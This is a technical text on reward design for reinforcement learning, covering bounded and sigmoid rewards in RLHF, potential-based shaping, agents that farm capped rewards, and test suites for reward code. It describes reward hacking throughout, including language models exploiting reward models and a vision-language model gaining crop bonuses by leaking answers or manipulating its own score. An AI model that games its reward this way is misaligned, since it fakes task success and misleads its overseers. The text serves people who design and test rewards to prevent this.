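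But a cap makes the best responses tie, which is less harmful than reversing their order. In the same model, very strong training on a perfect reward brings average quality close to 1. Average quality approaches 0.95 if the top 10% of responses tie, and 0.90 if the reward reverses their order. A cap therefore lowers quality when the high scores are accurate and may raise it when they are badly wrong.

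Zhang and colleagues trained models with rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria whose total lies between 0 and 1. A rubric can easily give the same score to an excellent answer and a merely great one, so they added criteria that separated the two. On medical questions, the trained model's win rate against a stronger model rose from 21.7% with the initial rubrics to 34.4% with the refined ones. The reward's range stayed the same, and the gain came from finer distinctions near the top.

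*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) found that many popular reward models are so sensitive that they give different scores to responses of equal quality. Grouping nearby scores into a few levels led to better policies. The training experiments used only one base model and one algorithm, so the result may not carry over to others.

Wang, Lin and colleagues consider rewards that must lie between 0 and B, with training that penalises movement from the starting policy. They prove that the best reward for the user is B for responses above a quality threshold and 0 for those below it. The threshold equals the average quality of the resulting policy's responses, so it differs from prompt to prompt.

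Their simplest example shows why such a crude reward can work. A model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values them at 1 and 2 respectively. With those values as rewards and β = 1, the neutral answer's probability rises to only 23%. With rewards of 0 and 3, it rises to 69%, because the exaggerated gap helps offset the model's initial tendency to give the slanted answer.

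They softened the threshold into a sigmoid for practical use, because small errors near a sharp threshold can flip the reward. They compared this soft threshold with a plain cap on two methods that steer a model's output without retraining it. The cap moved the average score from 3.26 to 3.29 with one method and from 3.10 to 2.96 with the other, while the soft threshold reached 3.40 and 3.37. A bound can work well or badly depending on where the flat parts lie. The same reward model both guided the output and scored it, but GPT-4, as a separate judge, also rated the soft threshold's responses at least as good as the alternatives in about two-thirds of comparisons.

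### Preference As Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested bounds in ordinary training. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model on scores from a reward model that has learned people's preferences. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), takes the score r of a response, subtracts the score of a reference answer from the starting model, and applies a sigmoid:

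$$r_{\text{RL}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the estimated probability that a person would prefer the response to the reference answer. Fu and colleagues average it over ten reference answers by default, though using just one worked about as well.

At the start of training, the two scores are similar, so the reward is near 0.5, where the sigmoid is steepest and a given increase in score raises the reward most. A response that scores 3 points above the reference gets a reward of 0.95, and further increases can add at most 0.05.

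Fu and colleagues want a bound partly because very high scores can lose their connection with quality. In their tests, the estimated preference matched an outside judge's verdicts fairly well up to about 0.8 and less well above that. They also want to protect the critic, a second network that predicts the return during training. Large rewards make returns vary more, which makes them harder to predict, and bad predictions then cause overly large changes to the policy. They prove that if every reward is smaller than 1 in size, the variance of the return is at most

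$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

This limit is too loose to explain much. With the γ of 0.999 used in the PAR experiments, it is one million, even though the sigmoid reward arrives only once, at the end of a response. The experiments' measurements are better evidence, since the critic's errors were smaller and steadier with PAR than with raw scores.

The main experiment used PPO, a widely used algorithm, to train Gemma2-2B, a small language model. It compared PAR with the raw score and seven other methods. The results below are for the methods that change the score itself, after one pass through the training data. The win rate is against the starting model, as judged by another language model and adjusted for length. MT-Bench is a conversation test scored out of 10.

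| Reward | Limits | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no reward | – | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | none | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Divided by its spread | none | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clipped near the running average | move with the average | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | above only | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 0 and 1 | 70.8% | 5.06 |

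The two rewards that always stay between 0 and 1 did best. Clipping failed completely, probably because its limits move. It keeps the reward within one standard deviation of the running average, so the cap rises as scores rise during training. Checking the limits only at the first step would not have revealed this.

Bounding the reward worked, but so did averaging the weights of five reward models, which gave a win rate of 60.7% without limiting the score.

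Not every bounded reward was safe. A sigmoid shifted to the right, which starts flat and then rises abruptly, lies between 0 and 1, but the model learned slowly and later exploited it. A sigmoid without the reference score performed much worse than PAR. When Fu and colleagues trained for a second pass, the win rate of the minimum-and-maximum method fell, while PAR's stayed high. The curve's position and slope seem to matter as much as its limits.

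Tests on another dataset gave more mixed results. With PPO, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B collapsed when trained on raw scores but Qwen3-4B did not, while all three remained stable with PAR. With GRPO, an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt and has no critic, PAR's benefit was smaller. Llama3.1-8B ended with a win rate of about 0.62 with PAR and 0.52 with raw scores, though both rates had been falling. Qwen3-4B did slightly better with raw scores, at 0.84 against 0.81 with PAR. Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that a steadier critic explains much of PAR's benefit.

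PAR's developers acknowledge that it does little to improve the best result a training run reaches. Its main advantage is that good results last longer, so exactly when training stops matters less. They tested it only on dialogue data.

Wang, Lin and colleagues later tested part of the claim on language models steered without retraining, and report that a bound reduced reward hacking there too. Their comparison of rescaling methods is weaker evidence. In one test, rescaling scores to a fixed range gave an average of 3.09, while rescaling them by their spread, which sets no limit, gave 2.65, below the unsteered model's 2.95. But the raw scores, which also have no set limit, gave 3.10. The steering method in this test also trains a network to predict the score of the finished response, much as a critic does, so we can't tell from this result whether a bound helps for any reason other than easier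 prediction.

### Bounded rewards for the wrong outcome

A bound limits the size of a wrong incentive but does not correct its direction. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with three possible responses and rewards that all lie between 0 and 1:

| Response | Starting frequency | Acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
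| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

C, the worst response, has the highest reward, but by only 0.02. Light training mostly replaces B with A, so average acceptability rises from 0.74 to 0.86 at 1/β = 25. Much stronger training shifts probability to C, and the average falls to 0.43 at 1/β = 300. Compressing all three rewards into a narrower range would delay this fall but would not change which response has the highest reward.

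*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates a similar rise and fall with five outputs, where both the reward and the true quality lie between 0 and 1. Training raised average quality from 0.31 to 0.67, but stronger training lowered it to 0.40. When the policy was restricted in how far it could move, quality ended at 0.60. The restriction didn't help with a different faulty reward, because the fault was close to the starting behaviour. Quality fell to 0.04 while the reward reached 0.87.

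### Agents that exploited a capped reward

In these examples, training finds the policy that the reward favours, and that policy is bad. Metoyer studied a bounded reward that favours a good policy, and found that agents could still fail to learn that policy.

The agent has three needs, which relate to exploring, picking up objects and opening doors. Each starts at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount g per step, up to a maximum of 1. Seeing a new view lowers the first need slightly, and picking up an object or moving a door removes the corresponding need. The drive D is the sum of the squared needs, and the agent earns whatever amount the drive falls by:

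$$r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}$$

The drive starts at D₀ = 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Without a discount, the rewards cancel as Delta's do, and an episode's total is D₀ − D_T, where D_T is the final drive. Since the drive can't fall below 0, the total can't exceed 0.75, and Metoyer proves that this limit also holds with a discount. An agent that keeps dropping and picking up the key earns a reward at each pick-up, but it has already lost the same amount while the need was growing.

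Metoyer calculated the returns of successful routes on 200 DoorKey layouts and found at least one return above 0.75 on every layout, at every growth rate. An agent that sees the whole layout therefore always has a better option than failing, but the trained agents saw only part of it at a time.

Metoyer trained agents with PPO for two million steps in each run. A run counted as farming if it didn't learn the task and the agent collected more than five repeated rewards per episode for pick-ups or door movements. In DoorKey, farming became more common as the needs grew faster:

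| Growth per step | Steps for a need to go from 0.5 to 1 | Runs that farmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/640 | 320 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/160 | 80 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/60 | 30 | 4 of 20 |
| 1/40 | 20 | 9 of 20, in each of two rounds |
| 1/30 | 15 | 18 of 20 |

Farming returned less than the best successful routes. Metoyer examined nine farming agents from a smaller set of runs at a growth rate of 1/20. Their average return was −0.94 and their best failed episode returned −0.54, while the best successful route on every layout returned at least 0.97. The agents kept one need low by handling the key, but the other two needs stayed near their maximum.

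Farming also depended on whether the algorithm rescaled the learning signal within each batch of experience. All the results in the table come from runs with rescaling. Without it, agents farmed the capped reward at 1/40 in none of 80 runs but farmed the uncapped event bonus in all 20. This suggests that the cap helped when there was no rescaling, although the two rewards also differ in other ways. In KeyCorridor, a related task, agents repeated pick-ups early in training but stopped, and every run solved the task.

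A second experiment gave the agents an action that reset all three needs to zero. In DoorKey, only 2 of 80 runs solved the task with this action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In KeyCorridor, none of the 20 runs solved the task with the action, and all 20 did without it. The DoorKey agents collected 93–96% of the 0.75 limit, while the best successful routes would have earned at least 1.46. Their behaviour stayed close to random, so they had not learned a strategy of resetting.

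Metoyer suggests that random behaviour already uses the reset action often enough to collect nearly the whole capped reward. The agent then has little to gain from that reward by changing its behaviour, and it reaches the goal too rarely to learn from the task reward. The experiments did not test this explanation.

The capped reward was useful before the agents could reset it. At a growth rate of 1/160, all 20 DoorKey runs succeeded with it, compared with 11 of 20 on the task reward alone. After the reset action was added, only 1 of 20 succeeded. A penalty of 0.01 per reset raised the number of successful runs only to 3, but a penalty of 0.1 restored it to 20, although Metoyer had predicted 3.

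## Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Shaping can cost the task no more than the range of its total over an episode, F_high − F_low. If the shaping terms added up to the same total in every episode, this range would be zero, and the best policy for the shaped reward would also be the best for the task. Potential-based shaping works this way. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and on each step the agent receives

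$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Without a discount, the agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses the same amount when it moves back. In Klassen's bicycle example, a move towards the goal still earns an extra 3, but a move away now loses 3. Going forward and back therefore nets −2 instead of 1.

### The telescoping proof

Suppose that a trajectory passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with potentials Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on. Over three steps, the discounted shaping adds up to

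$$(\gamma\Phi_1 - \Phi_0) + \gamma(\gamma\Phi_2 - \Phi_1) + \gamma^2(\gamma\Phi_3 - \Phi_2) = \gamma^3\Phi_3 - \Phi_0$$

Each step adds the potential of the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts the same amount. Only the two ends remain. If an episode has T steps, with shaping payments F₁ to F_T, then

$$F_1 + \gamma F_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} F_T = \gamma^T\Phi_T - \Phi_0$$

When the last state's potential is zero, this total is −Φ₀, whatever the agent did on the way. The policy has no influence on where an episode starts, so shaping changes every policy's average return by the same amount:

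$$J(\pi) = J_R(\pi) - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)]$$

This shaping keeps all policies in the same order. It also keeps the differences between their scores, so a policy that scores within 0.1 of the best on the shaped reward also scores within 0.1 of the best on the task.

Metoyer's drive reward is also a difference between successive states, but the agent keeps its gains when the episode ends, so the total reward still depends on its behaviour.

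### Repairing the delivery robot

The delivery robot's potential can be defined as 0.1 times the number of different checkpoints it has visited, reset to zero when the episode ends. With no discount, the robot still receives 0.1 when it first enters a checkpoint, but it loses the sum of these rewards on its last step. The step penalty and the crash penalty of 1.0 don't change.

| Trajectory | Once-only bonus | Potential |
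|---|---|---|
| Parked for 50 steps | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Crash on the first step | −1.01 | −1.01 |
| Four checkpoints, no delivery | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| Delivery on the last step | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Fastest delivery | 1.30 | 0.90 |

The robot that tours the checkpoints has lost its false gain and now scores the same as the parked one. The margin between the worst delivery and the best failure is still 1.0.

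The step and crash penalties do not have the potential form, so the new shaping preserves the best policy for deliveries, steps and crashes combined, and the designer has to treat all three as the task. The robot that delivers quickly on 60% of its runs and tours the checkpoints on the rest now scores 0.34. The one that delivers slowly on 70% and otherwise stays parked scores 0.20. The checkpoints no longer affect this comparison, but the step penalty still puts the less reliable robot ahead.

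### The theorem of 1999

Ng, Harada and Russell proved a result in each direction:

- If F has the potential form, the shaped reward and the task reward have the same optimal policies, whatever the environment and the task reward.
- If F does not have this form, there is some environment and some task reward for which no policy that is optimal for the shaped reward is optimal for the task.

The first result assumes that the potential is a fixed function of the state. With a discount below 1, the potential must also be bounded, so that the last term of the sum vanishes in a task that never ends. Without a discount, Klassen's version assumes that every policy eventually reaches a final state, where the agent can earn no more reward and the potential is zero.

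Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that, without discounting, the shaping rewards around any loop of states must add up to zero, since otherwise the agent could gain reward by repeating the loop. With a discount, a loop of L steps from state s adds (γ^L − 1)Φ(s), which need not be zero. Bahrpeyma points out that individual steps in a loop can earn positive shaping rewards. But looping cannot raise a policy's score, because the total shaping reward for the whole trajectory still depends only on where it starts and ends.

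The second result means that no other kind of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment, though other kinds can do so in some environments. For example, the once-only checkpoint bonus is not potential-based, but it leaves the best policy unchanged in the robot's building because every delivery there passes all four checkpoints and earns the same extra 0.4.

In another building, the robot might choose between a 10-step route that avoids the checkpoints and a 30-step route that passes all four. The short route returns 0.90, and the long one returns 1 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 1.10, so the bonus makes the robot take the detour. With the potential, the long route returns only 0.70.

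A designer who knows the environment can therefore use a wider range of shaping terms. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* describes the full set of changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. Bahrpeyma describes Generalized Reward Matching, a method that accepts any bonus in an episodic task if later deductions cancel it in full before the episode ends. A later deduction must be larger to offset the discount. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 on step 2 requires a deduction of 0.162 on step 50.

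### Conditions that code can break

A designer can test an implementation by running the shaping code on recorded or invented trajectories. For each trajectory, the test multiplies every shaping reward by the trainer's discount for that step and compares the sum with −Φ(s₀). For the robot, which starts with no checkpoints visited, the sum should always be 0. The test trajectories need to cover every way an episode can end, because a run that ends with a delivery won't reveal an error in how the code handles crashes.

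*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that shaping can change the best policy if final states have potentials other than zero. In one example, an agent can enter either of two final states. The first has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of 0, the agent receives 1,000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. For any γ above about 0.1, it therefore prefers the first state, despite the lower task reward.

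Skipping the shaping reward on the last step, as Grześ had suggested in earlier work, does not solve this because the agent then keeps the potential of the state just before the end. The touring robot would keep its 0.40, and its return would rise back to −0.10.

Grześ requires the potential to be zero wherever a trajectory stops, including at a time limit. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) instead keeps the ordinary potential at the time limit, which leaves a remainder of γ^T Φ(s_T). In that paper's tasks, with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, the remainder is at most about 4% of the largest potential. With the same discount and the robot's 50 steps, it would be 61% of the final potential. For a robot that has visited every checkpoint, and so has a potential of 0.40, the remainder would be 0.24, or the full 0.40 without a discount.

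The right rule depends on how the trainer treats the time limit. If running out of time ends the task, as it does for the robot, the potential of the last state has to be zero. Some trainers instead treat the limit as an interruption and add an estimate of what the agent would have earned by continuing. A correct estimate for the shaped reward is already lower by the potential of the last state, which cancels the remainder. The designer should then leave the potential unchanged, and either include the estimate in the test or compare the shaping total with γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

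The shaping code and the trainer also have to use the same discount. If the code uses γ_F and the trainer uses γ, the total contains an extra amount:

$$(\gamma_F - \gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\,\Phi(s_{t+1})$$

This amount depends on how long the agent spends in states with high potential. Suppose the robot's shaping code adds the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), while the trainer uses γ = 0.99. A robot that visits the checkpoints on steps 2, 4, 6 and 8 and then waits receives about 0.38 in discounted bonuses. The final deduction of 0.40 comes so late that discounting reduces it to 0.24. The robot therefore gains 0.14 from shaping, and at γ = 0.95 it would gain 0.30. A test would catch this mismatch if it read the discount from the trainer's settings, but not if it reused the shaping code's own discount.

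Finally, the state has to contain everything that the potential uses. If it records only the robot's position, the same movement from the same place can earn 0.1 in one episode and nothing in another, depending on which checkpoints the robot has already visited. The designer therefore has to add a list of visited checkpoints to the state. Ng, Harada and Russell did something similar for a grid world in which the agent collects numbered flags in order. To test this condition, the designer brings the robot to the same recorded state by different routes and checks that the potential is the same each time.

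Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that the telescoping sum holds for every trajectory even when the agent cannot observe the whole state, so shaping still does not favour any policy over another, apart from the remainder at the time limit. But learning may become harder, because the agent has to predict rewards that depend on parts of the state it cannot observe.

### Potentials that change during training

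A designer may want to revise the potential as training goes on. Bahrpeyma gives the form that keeps the guarantee, which Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012:

$$F_k(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi_{k+1}(s') - \Phi_k(s)$$

Here Φ_k is the version in use when the agent leaves state s, and Φ_{k+1} is the version in use when it arrives at s′. The next step subtracts Φ_{k+1}(s′), so the terms still cancel.

For example, suppose the robot has visited all four checkpoints when the designer raises the potential from 0.1 to 0.2 per checkpoint. On that step, the robot has to receive 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, even if it stands still. It then loses 0.8 at the end of the episode, and its shaping total is zero. If the code uses the new potential for both terms, the robot receives nothing on that step and finishes with a total of −0.4.

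Algorithms that store past steps and learn from them again can cause the same error. If the software updates the arrival potential of a stored step but keeps the old departure potential, the terms no longer cancel. The software can safely recompute both from the current potential function, but the agent then learns from a series of different shaped rewards. Each of these rewards preserves the best policy, but the theorem does not establish whether a learning algorithm will still find that policy as the rewards change.

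Some methods derive the potential from the agent's own estimates. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the agent's estimates of the reward it can expect from each state. Khabibullaev and Dandekar report that this improved learning in some environments and worsened it in others. Bahrpeyma warns that such a potential depends on both the learning program and the environment, so a guarantee for the two combined does not carry over to the original task.

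### Effects on learning

The theorem concerns optimal policies. It does not cover how fast an agent learns, how it behaves during training, or which policy it has when training stops.

Some simpler algorithms keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return from each action in each state. For these algorithms, Wiewiora (2003) showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial Q-values equal the potential. The potential therefore serves as a first guess at how good each state is, and a poor guess takes time to correct. Bahrpeyma cautions that this equivalence does not automatically extend to neural networks.

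The ideal guess is the highest average return that the agent can get from each state. For the flag task, Ng, Harada and Russell estimated it as

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

where n is the number of the five subgoals completed and t is the estimated number of steps for the trip. After two subgoals, this puts half of the steps still ahead.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how much the choice of potential matters. They trained agents with PPO on two 9×9 grid worlds, each with a barrier with one opening. The barrier is a wall in SimpleCrossing and a line of lava in LavaCrossing, where stepping into the lava ends the episode with a task reward of 0. The agents had no memory and saw only a square of 7×7 or 5×5 cells.

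One potential was the negative straight-line distance to the goal, and the other was the negative length of the shortest path around obstacles. Both started at −1 and were zero at the goal and in lava. A third reward, the "naive" bonus, gave credit for any reduction in straight-line distance but subtracted nothing when the agent moved away. Each version had ten training runs. In the table, the learning score is the area under the success curve, which is close to the average success rate over training. The death rate covers the first 500,000 of 3 million steps.

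| LavaCrossing | Learning score, 7×7 | Learning score, 5×5 | Early deaths, 7×7 | Early deaths, 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.56 | 0.44 | 22.5% | 18.7% |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.45 | 53.3% | 58.2% |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.79 | 28.9% | 43.0% |
| Naive bonus | 0.00 | not tested | 7.7% | not tested |

Agents learned faster with the shortest-path potential than with the task reward alone in both views, although the difference was barely statistically significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499). The straight-line potential made no clear difference. Without shaping, the agents mainly struggled to find the opening, and only the shortest path leads through it.

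The extra deaths follow from the rule that final states have a potential of zero. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential is −0.5, so a step into lava earns a shaping reward of 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns only about 0.12. Over a whole episode, shaping adds the same amount to a death as to a success, so lava is never the best choice. But early in training, an agent also responds to the immediate reward.

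Designers can check for this before training by comparing the shaping reward for entering each final state with that for the best ordinary step. The robot's potential is never negative, so it has the opposite effect. A robot that has visited every checkpoint loses 0.4 whether it crashes or delivers, so its reward for the final step of a delivery falls from 0.99 to 0.59.

In SimpleCrossing with the smaller view, potential-based shaping lowered the scores. The task reward alone gave a learning score of 0.94, the straight-line potential 0.82 and the shortest-path potential 0.65. Three of the ten shortest-path runs never learned the task. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected a side effect of the discount, which becomes visible when the shaping payment is split in two:

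$$F(s, s') = \big[\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + (\gamma - 1)\,\Phi(s')$$

The second part is positive whenever the potential is negative. An agent that stands still at the start, where the potential is −1, receives 0.01 on every step. In the failed runs, episodes that timed out had a higher undiscounted total (2.51–2.77) than those that reached the goal (2.11–2.14).

To test this explanation, they added 1 to every potential except those of the final states, so that standing still no longer earned anything. Two of ten runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown. The experiments used small grids and one set of PPO settings, so results may differ on other tasks.

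### Shaping without the potential form

The naive bonus used the same distances as the straight-line potential, but none of its 20 runs learned either task. An agent that steps back and forth between two neighbouring cells can collect a discounted total of about 2.0, comparable to the return for reaching the goal. In tests at the end of training, the agents looped in almost every episode.

Other rewards without the potential form have worked well. Wang and colleagues, whose study of rewards written by language models appeared earlier, did not require this form. The generated rewards made no correction for the discount, and some included penalties for making no progress. The language model either wrote a reward in one attempt or revised it up to three times after short training runs. These are the agents' success rates:

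| Task | Task reward only | One attempt | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% |

Results varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. In DoorKey-8×8, Wang and colleagues estimate that 96% of the variation came from which reward the language model wrote, although the uncertainty interval runs from 66% to 100%. The benefit of revision is also less certain than it looks in the table, because the model received different instructions in the two conditions. When Wang and colleagues gave it the same instructions in both, none of six comparisons showed a statistically reliable difference.

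These results show that shaping can work without the potential form, but they do not show how to tell before training which rewards will work. Adding up the shaping reward around a loop would have exposed at least one bad reward in advance. An agent that received 0.02 for every forward step would earn 0.08 for each lap of a square with sides one cell long, and it could repeat the lap until the episode ended.

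### How the guarantee compares with the four properties

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the task reward, even when that reward is wrong. If the robot's crash penalty were still 0.3, crashing at once would beat parking with or without the potential. A parity check would reveal this fault, but the telescoping test would miss it because the shaping code is correct.

Parity, dominance, monotonicity and boundedness apply to the whole reward, so they can reveal faults in the task reward as well as in the shaping. But a reward that has all four may still change the best policy. For example, suppose a robot cannot crash, the step penalty counts as part of its task, and it earns 0.1 per checkpoint only if it delivers. This reward has all four properties, because a failed run earns no bonus, every delivery outranks every failure, each extra checkpoint raises the reward, and the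 total bonus can't exceed 0.4. In the building with two routes, the robot would still take the 30-step detour.

Potential-based shaping can also fail some of these tests without changing the best policy. Under the robot's potential, the reward for the delivery step falls as the number of visited checkpoints rises, which seems to violate monotonicity. The return does not fall, because the robot has already received the difference. A potential of 100 per checkpoint would add nothing to the episode's total but would break almost any limit on single rewards.

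Enforcing such a limit by clipping each shaping term can break the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. If each term is clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2, the touring robot collects four bonuses of 0.1 but loses only 0.2 at the end, so it gains 0.2 over the parked robot. Limiting the potential itself is safer. If every potential lies between 0 and P, each shaping term lies between −P and γP, and the terms still cancel.

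## Writing and running the checks on a reward's settings

Each of these checks can reveal faults that the others miss, so a designer needs all of them. It makes sense to run them in order of increasing effort: arithmetic on the settings, a short table of reference trajectories, a search through generated inputs, and finally an exhaustive check of a small model.

### Arithmetic on the settings

The first stage is the arithmetic already used for dominance and boundedness, which needs only the weights, caps, step limit, discount and ending rules.

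*When Should a VLM Look?* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a calculation of this kind for a model that answers questions about images. The model can request up to six crops, each an enlarged part of the image. A correct answer earns 1. A crop that helped earns a bonus, but only if the final answer is correct, and every other crop incurs a penalty of 0.05. The total reward is therefore at least 1 − 6 × 0.05 = 0.7 for a correct answer and at most 0 for a wrong one, so the reward has dominance with a margin of 0.7. Doubling the penalty would cut the margin to 0.4.

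With the same settings, a cap on the bonuses keeps the reward for correct answers between 0.7 and 1.7, and wrong answers earn between −0.3 and 0. The e/D ratio is therefore 1, so a more accurate policy could still score lower despite the margin between correct and wrong answers.

Their next calculation combines the settings with a measurement. A worthless crop sometimes earns a bonus by luck. That bonus can't exceed 0.475, and a crop without a bonus costs 0.05, so requesting worthless crops loses reward on average if the share α that earns a bonus satisfies

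$$\alpha < \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.475} \approx 9.5\%$$

Before training, Peng, Liu and colleagues estimated this share at about 2.5% for multiple-choice questions. They point out that nothing keeps it at that level as the model changes.

If a reward passes this arithmetic check, the result holds for every possible run, including runs nobody has thought of. But the check applies only to the settings as the designer understands them. If the designer intends a bonus to be given only once and the code gives it at every entry, the reward fails in practice despite passing the check.

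An automated scan of the code can catch some of these errors. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write 32,112 tasks for agents that operate a computer through its screen, each with its own reward program. A scan rejected any program that contained one of six forbidden patterns. Most of these patterns give credit without a real check, for example by returning a fixed score for success, marking something as verified without computing anything, or giving credit merely because a file exists. Each program also had to give 0 to the task's starting state and 1 to a correctly solved state.

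Wang, Lu and colleagues had one model prepare the solved state and another write the reward program without seeing the first model's scripts. They separated the two jobs because a model that does both tends to check for its own construction steps instead of the finished task. A designer who works out the expected test results by reading the reward code runs a similar risk.

Later filters rejected about 4,400 (12%) of the tasks that had passed all of these checks. Some of those tasks were unclear, too easy or impossible, so 12% is not the rate of faulty rewards. Wang, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the scan does not eliminate reward hacking. Their rewards also depend only on the final state, so a clean edit gets the same reward as a destructive series of actions that ends in the same state.

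### A table of reference trajectories

The second stage runs the actual reward code on a few trajectories that the designer writes by hand. For the delivery robot, these should include an idle run, an immediate crash, a run that repeats a rewarded event, a slow success and a fast success. They should also include the checkpoint tour, because it revealed a false gain that the idle and crash runs did not reveal.

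The test suite can be short:

```
# Read these from the trainer's settings, not from a copy
gamma = trainer.discount
limit = trainer.step_limit
eps   = 0.000001                # allowance for rounding

failures  = [idle, crash_at_once, repeat_checkpoint, tour]
successes = [deliver_on_last_step, deliver_fast]
runs      = failures + successes

total(run, terms) = sum over steps t of
                    gamma^(t-1) * reward(run, t, terms)

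test neutrality:
    |total(idle, shaping)| <= eps

test no_false_gain:
    for run in failures:
        total(run, all) <= total(idle, all) + eps

test dominance:
    lowest total(successes, all) > highest total(failures, all) + eps

test monotonicity:
    for (worse, better) in step_pairs:
        reward(better) >= reward(worse) - eps
    for (worse, better) in run_pairs:
        total(better, all) >= total(worse, all) - eps

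test bounds:
    for run in runs:
        every single reward is between -1.5 and 1.5
        total(run, all) is between -1.5 - eps and 1.5 + eps

test checkpoint_sum:
    for run in runs:
        |total(run, checkpoints)| <= eps
```

Each pair in the monotonicity test differs in only one quantity, such as the number of steps. The last test checks that the checkpoint rewards cancel over an episode, as they should in the potential-based version, where the starting potential is 0. The tests need a rounding allowance because computers store numbers such as 0.01 inexactly, so two totals that should both be −0.50 may differ slightly.

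These are the results with a limit of 50 steps and no discount:

| Check | Original | Repaired | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality: shaping return when parked | fail (−0.50) | fail (−0.50) | fail (−0.50) |
| Largest false gain over parking | fail (2.50) | fail (0.40) | pass (0) |
| Dominance margin | fail (−1.10) | pass (1.00) | pass (1.00) |
| Monotonicity of single rewards | pass | pass | fail |
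| Monotonicity of returns | pass | pass | pass |
| Single rewards within ±1.5 | pass | pass | pass |
| Returns within ±1.5 | fail (2.00) | pass | pass |
| Checkpoint rewards add up to 0 | fail | fail | pass |

No version passes every check, but the neutrality failures and the potential-based version's monotonicity failure are harmless, for the reasons given earlier. The designer can accept them, but should record the reason and the expected value for each, so that the test still flags any change in the value.

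A pass at this stage shows only that the code gives the right results for the runs the designer included.

### Listing the ways to earn undeserved credit

One way to find missing runs is to list how an agent might collect a bonus without doing the work, and to name the part of the reward that prevents it. Peng, Liu and colleagues made such a list for their crop bonus. The bonus depends on two differences in U, a score for how strongly the model favours the correct answer:

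$$D = U_{\text{crop}} - U_{\text{no crop}}, \qquad E = U_{\text{crop}} - U_{\text{random}}$$

D compares using the requested crop with answering at once, and E compares using that crop with using random patches of the same image. For multiple-choice questions, a crop gets a bonus only if both differences exceed 0.05 and the final answer is correct.

| Behaviour | What blocks the credit |
|---|---|
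| Putting the answer in the text of the request | The text can raise the scores for the crop and the random patches equally, in which case it cancels in E |
| Making a request that helps although the crop's content does not | E is near 0 |
| Requesting a crop when the answer is already settled | D is at most 0.05 |
| Repeating requests or making malformed ones | Each executed request without a bonus costs 0.05 |

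Each row can become a reference trajectory, with a test to check that the behaviour earns nothing. The list covers only individual behaviours, because Peng, Liu and colleagues exclude combinations. They also exclude manipulation of the score itself, which is a possible weakness because U comes from the model they are training.

### Comparing the ranking with a person's

The trajectory alignment coefficient, proposed in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measures how well a reward's ranking of trajectories agrees with a person's. This puts a number on one of Knox and colleagues' sanity checks. For every pair that the person has compared, the designer checks whether the returns are in the same order, and then calculates

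$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)}}$$

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for a complete reversal.

Suppose the robot's designer ranks the fast delivery first and the slow one second. The three failures without a crash tie for third place, and the crash comes last. The six runs form 15 pairs, of which the designer ranks 12 and ties 3.

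| Version | Same order | Opposite order | Tied only by the designer | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0.45 |
| Repaired | 12 | 0 | 3 | 0.89 |
| Potential-based | 12 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The repaired version loses points only because it separates failures that the designer considers equally bad.

The coefficient weights every reversed pair equally. Ranking a slow delivery above a fast one lowers the coefficient as much as ranking a crash above parking, so the designer should also read the list of reversed pairs.

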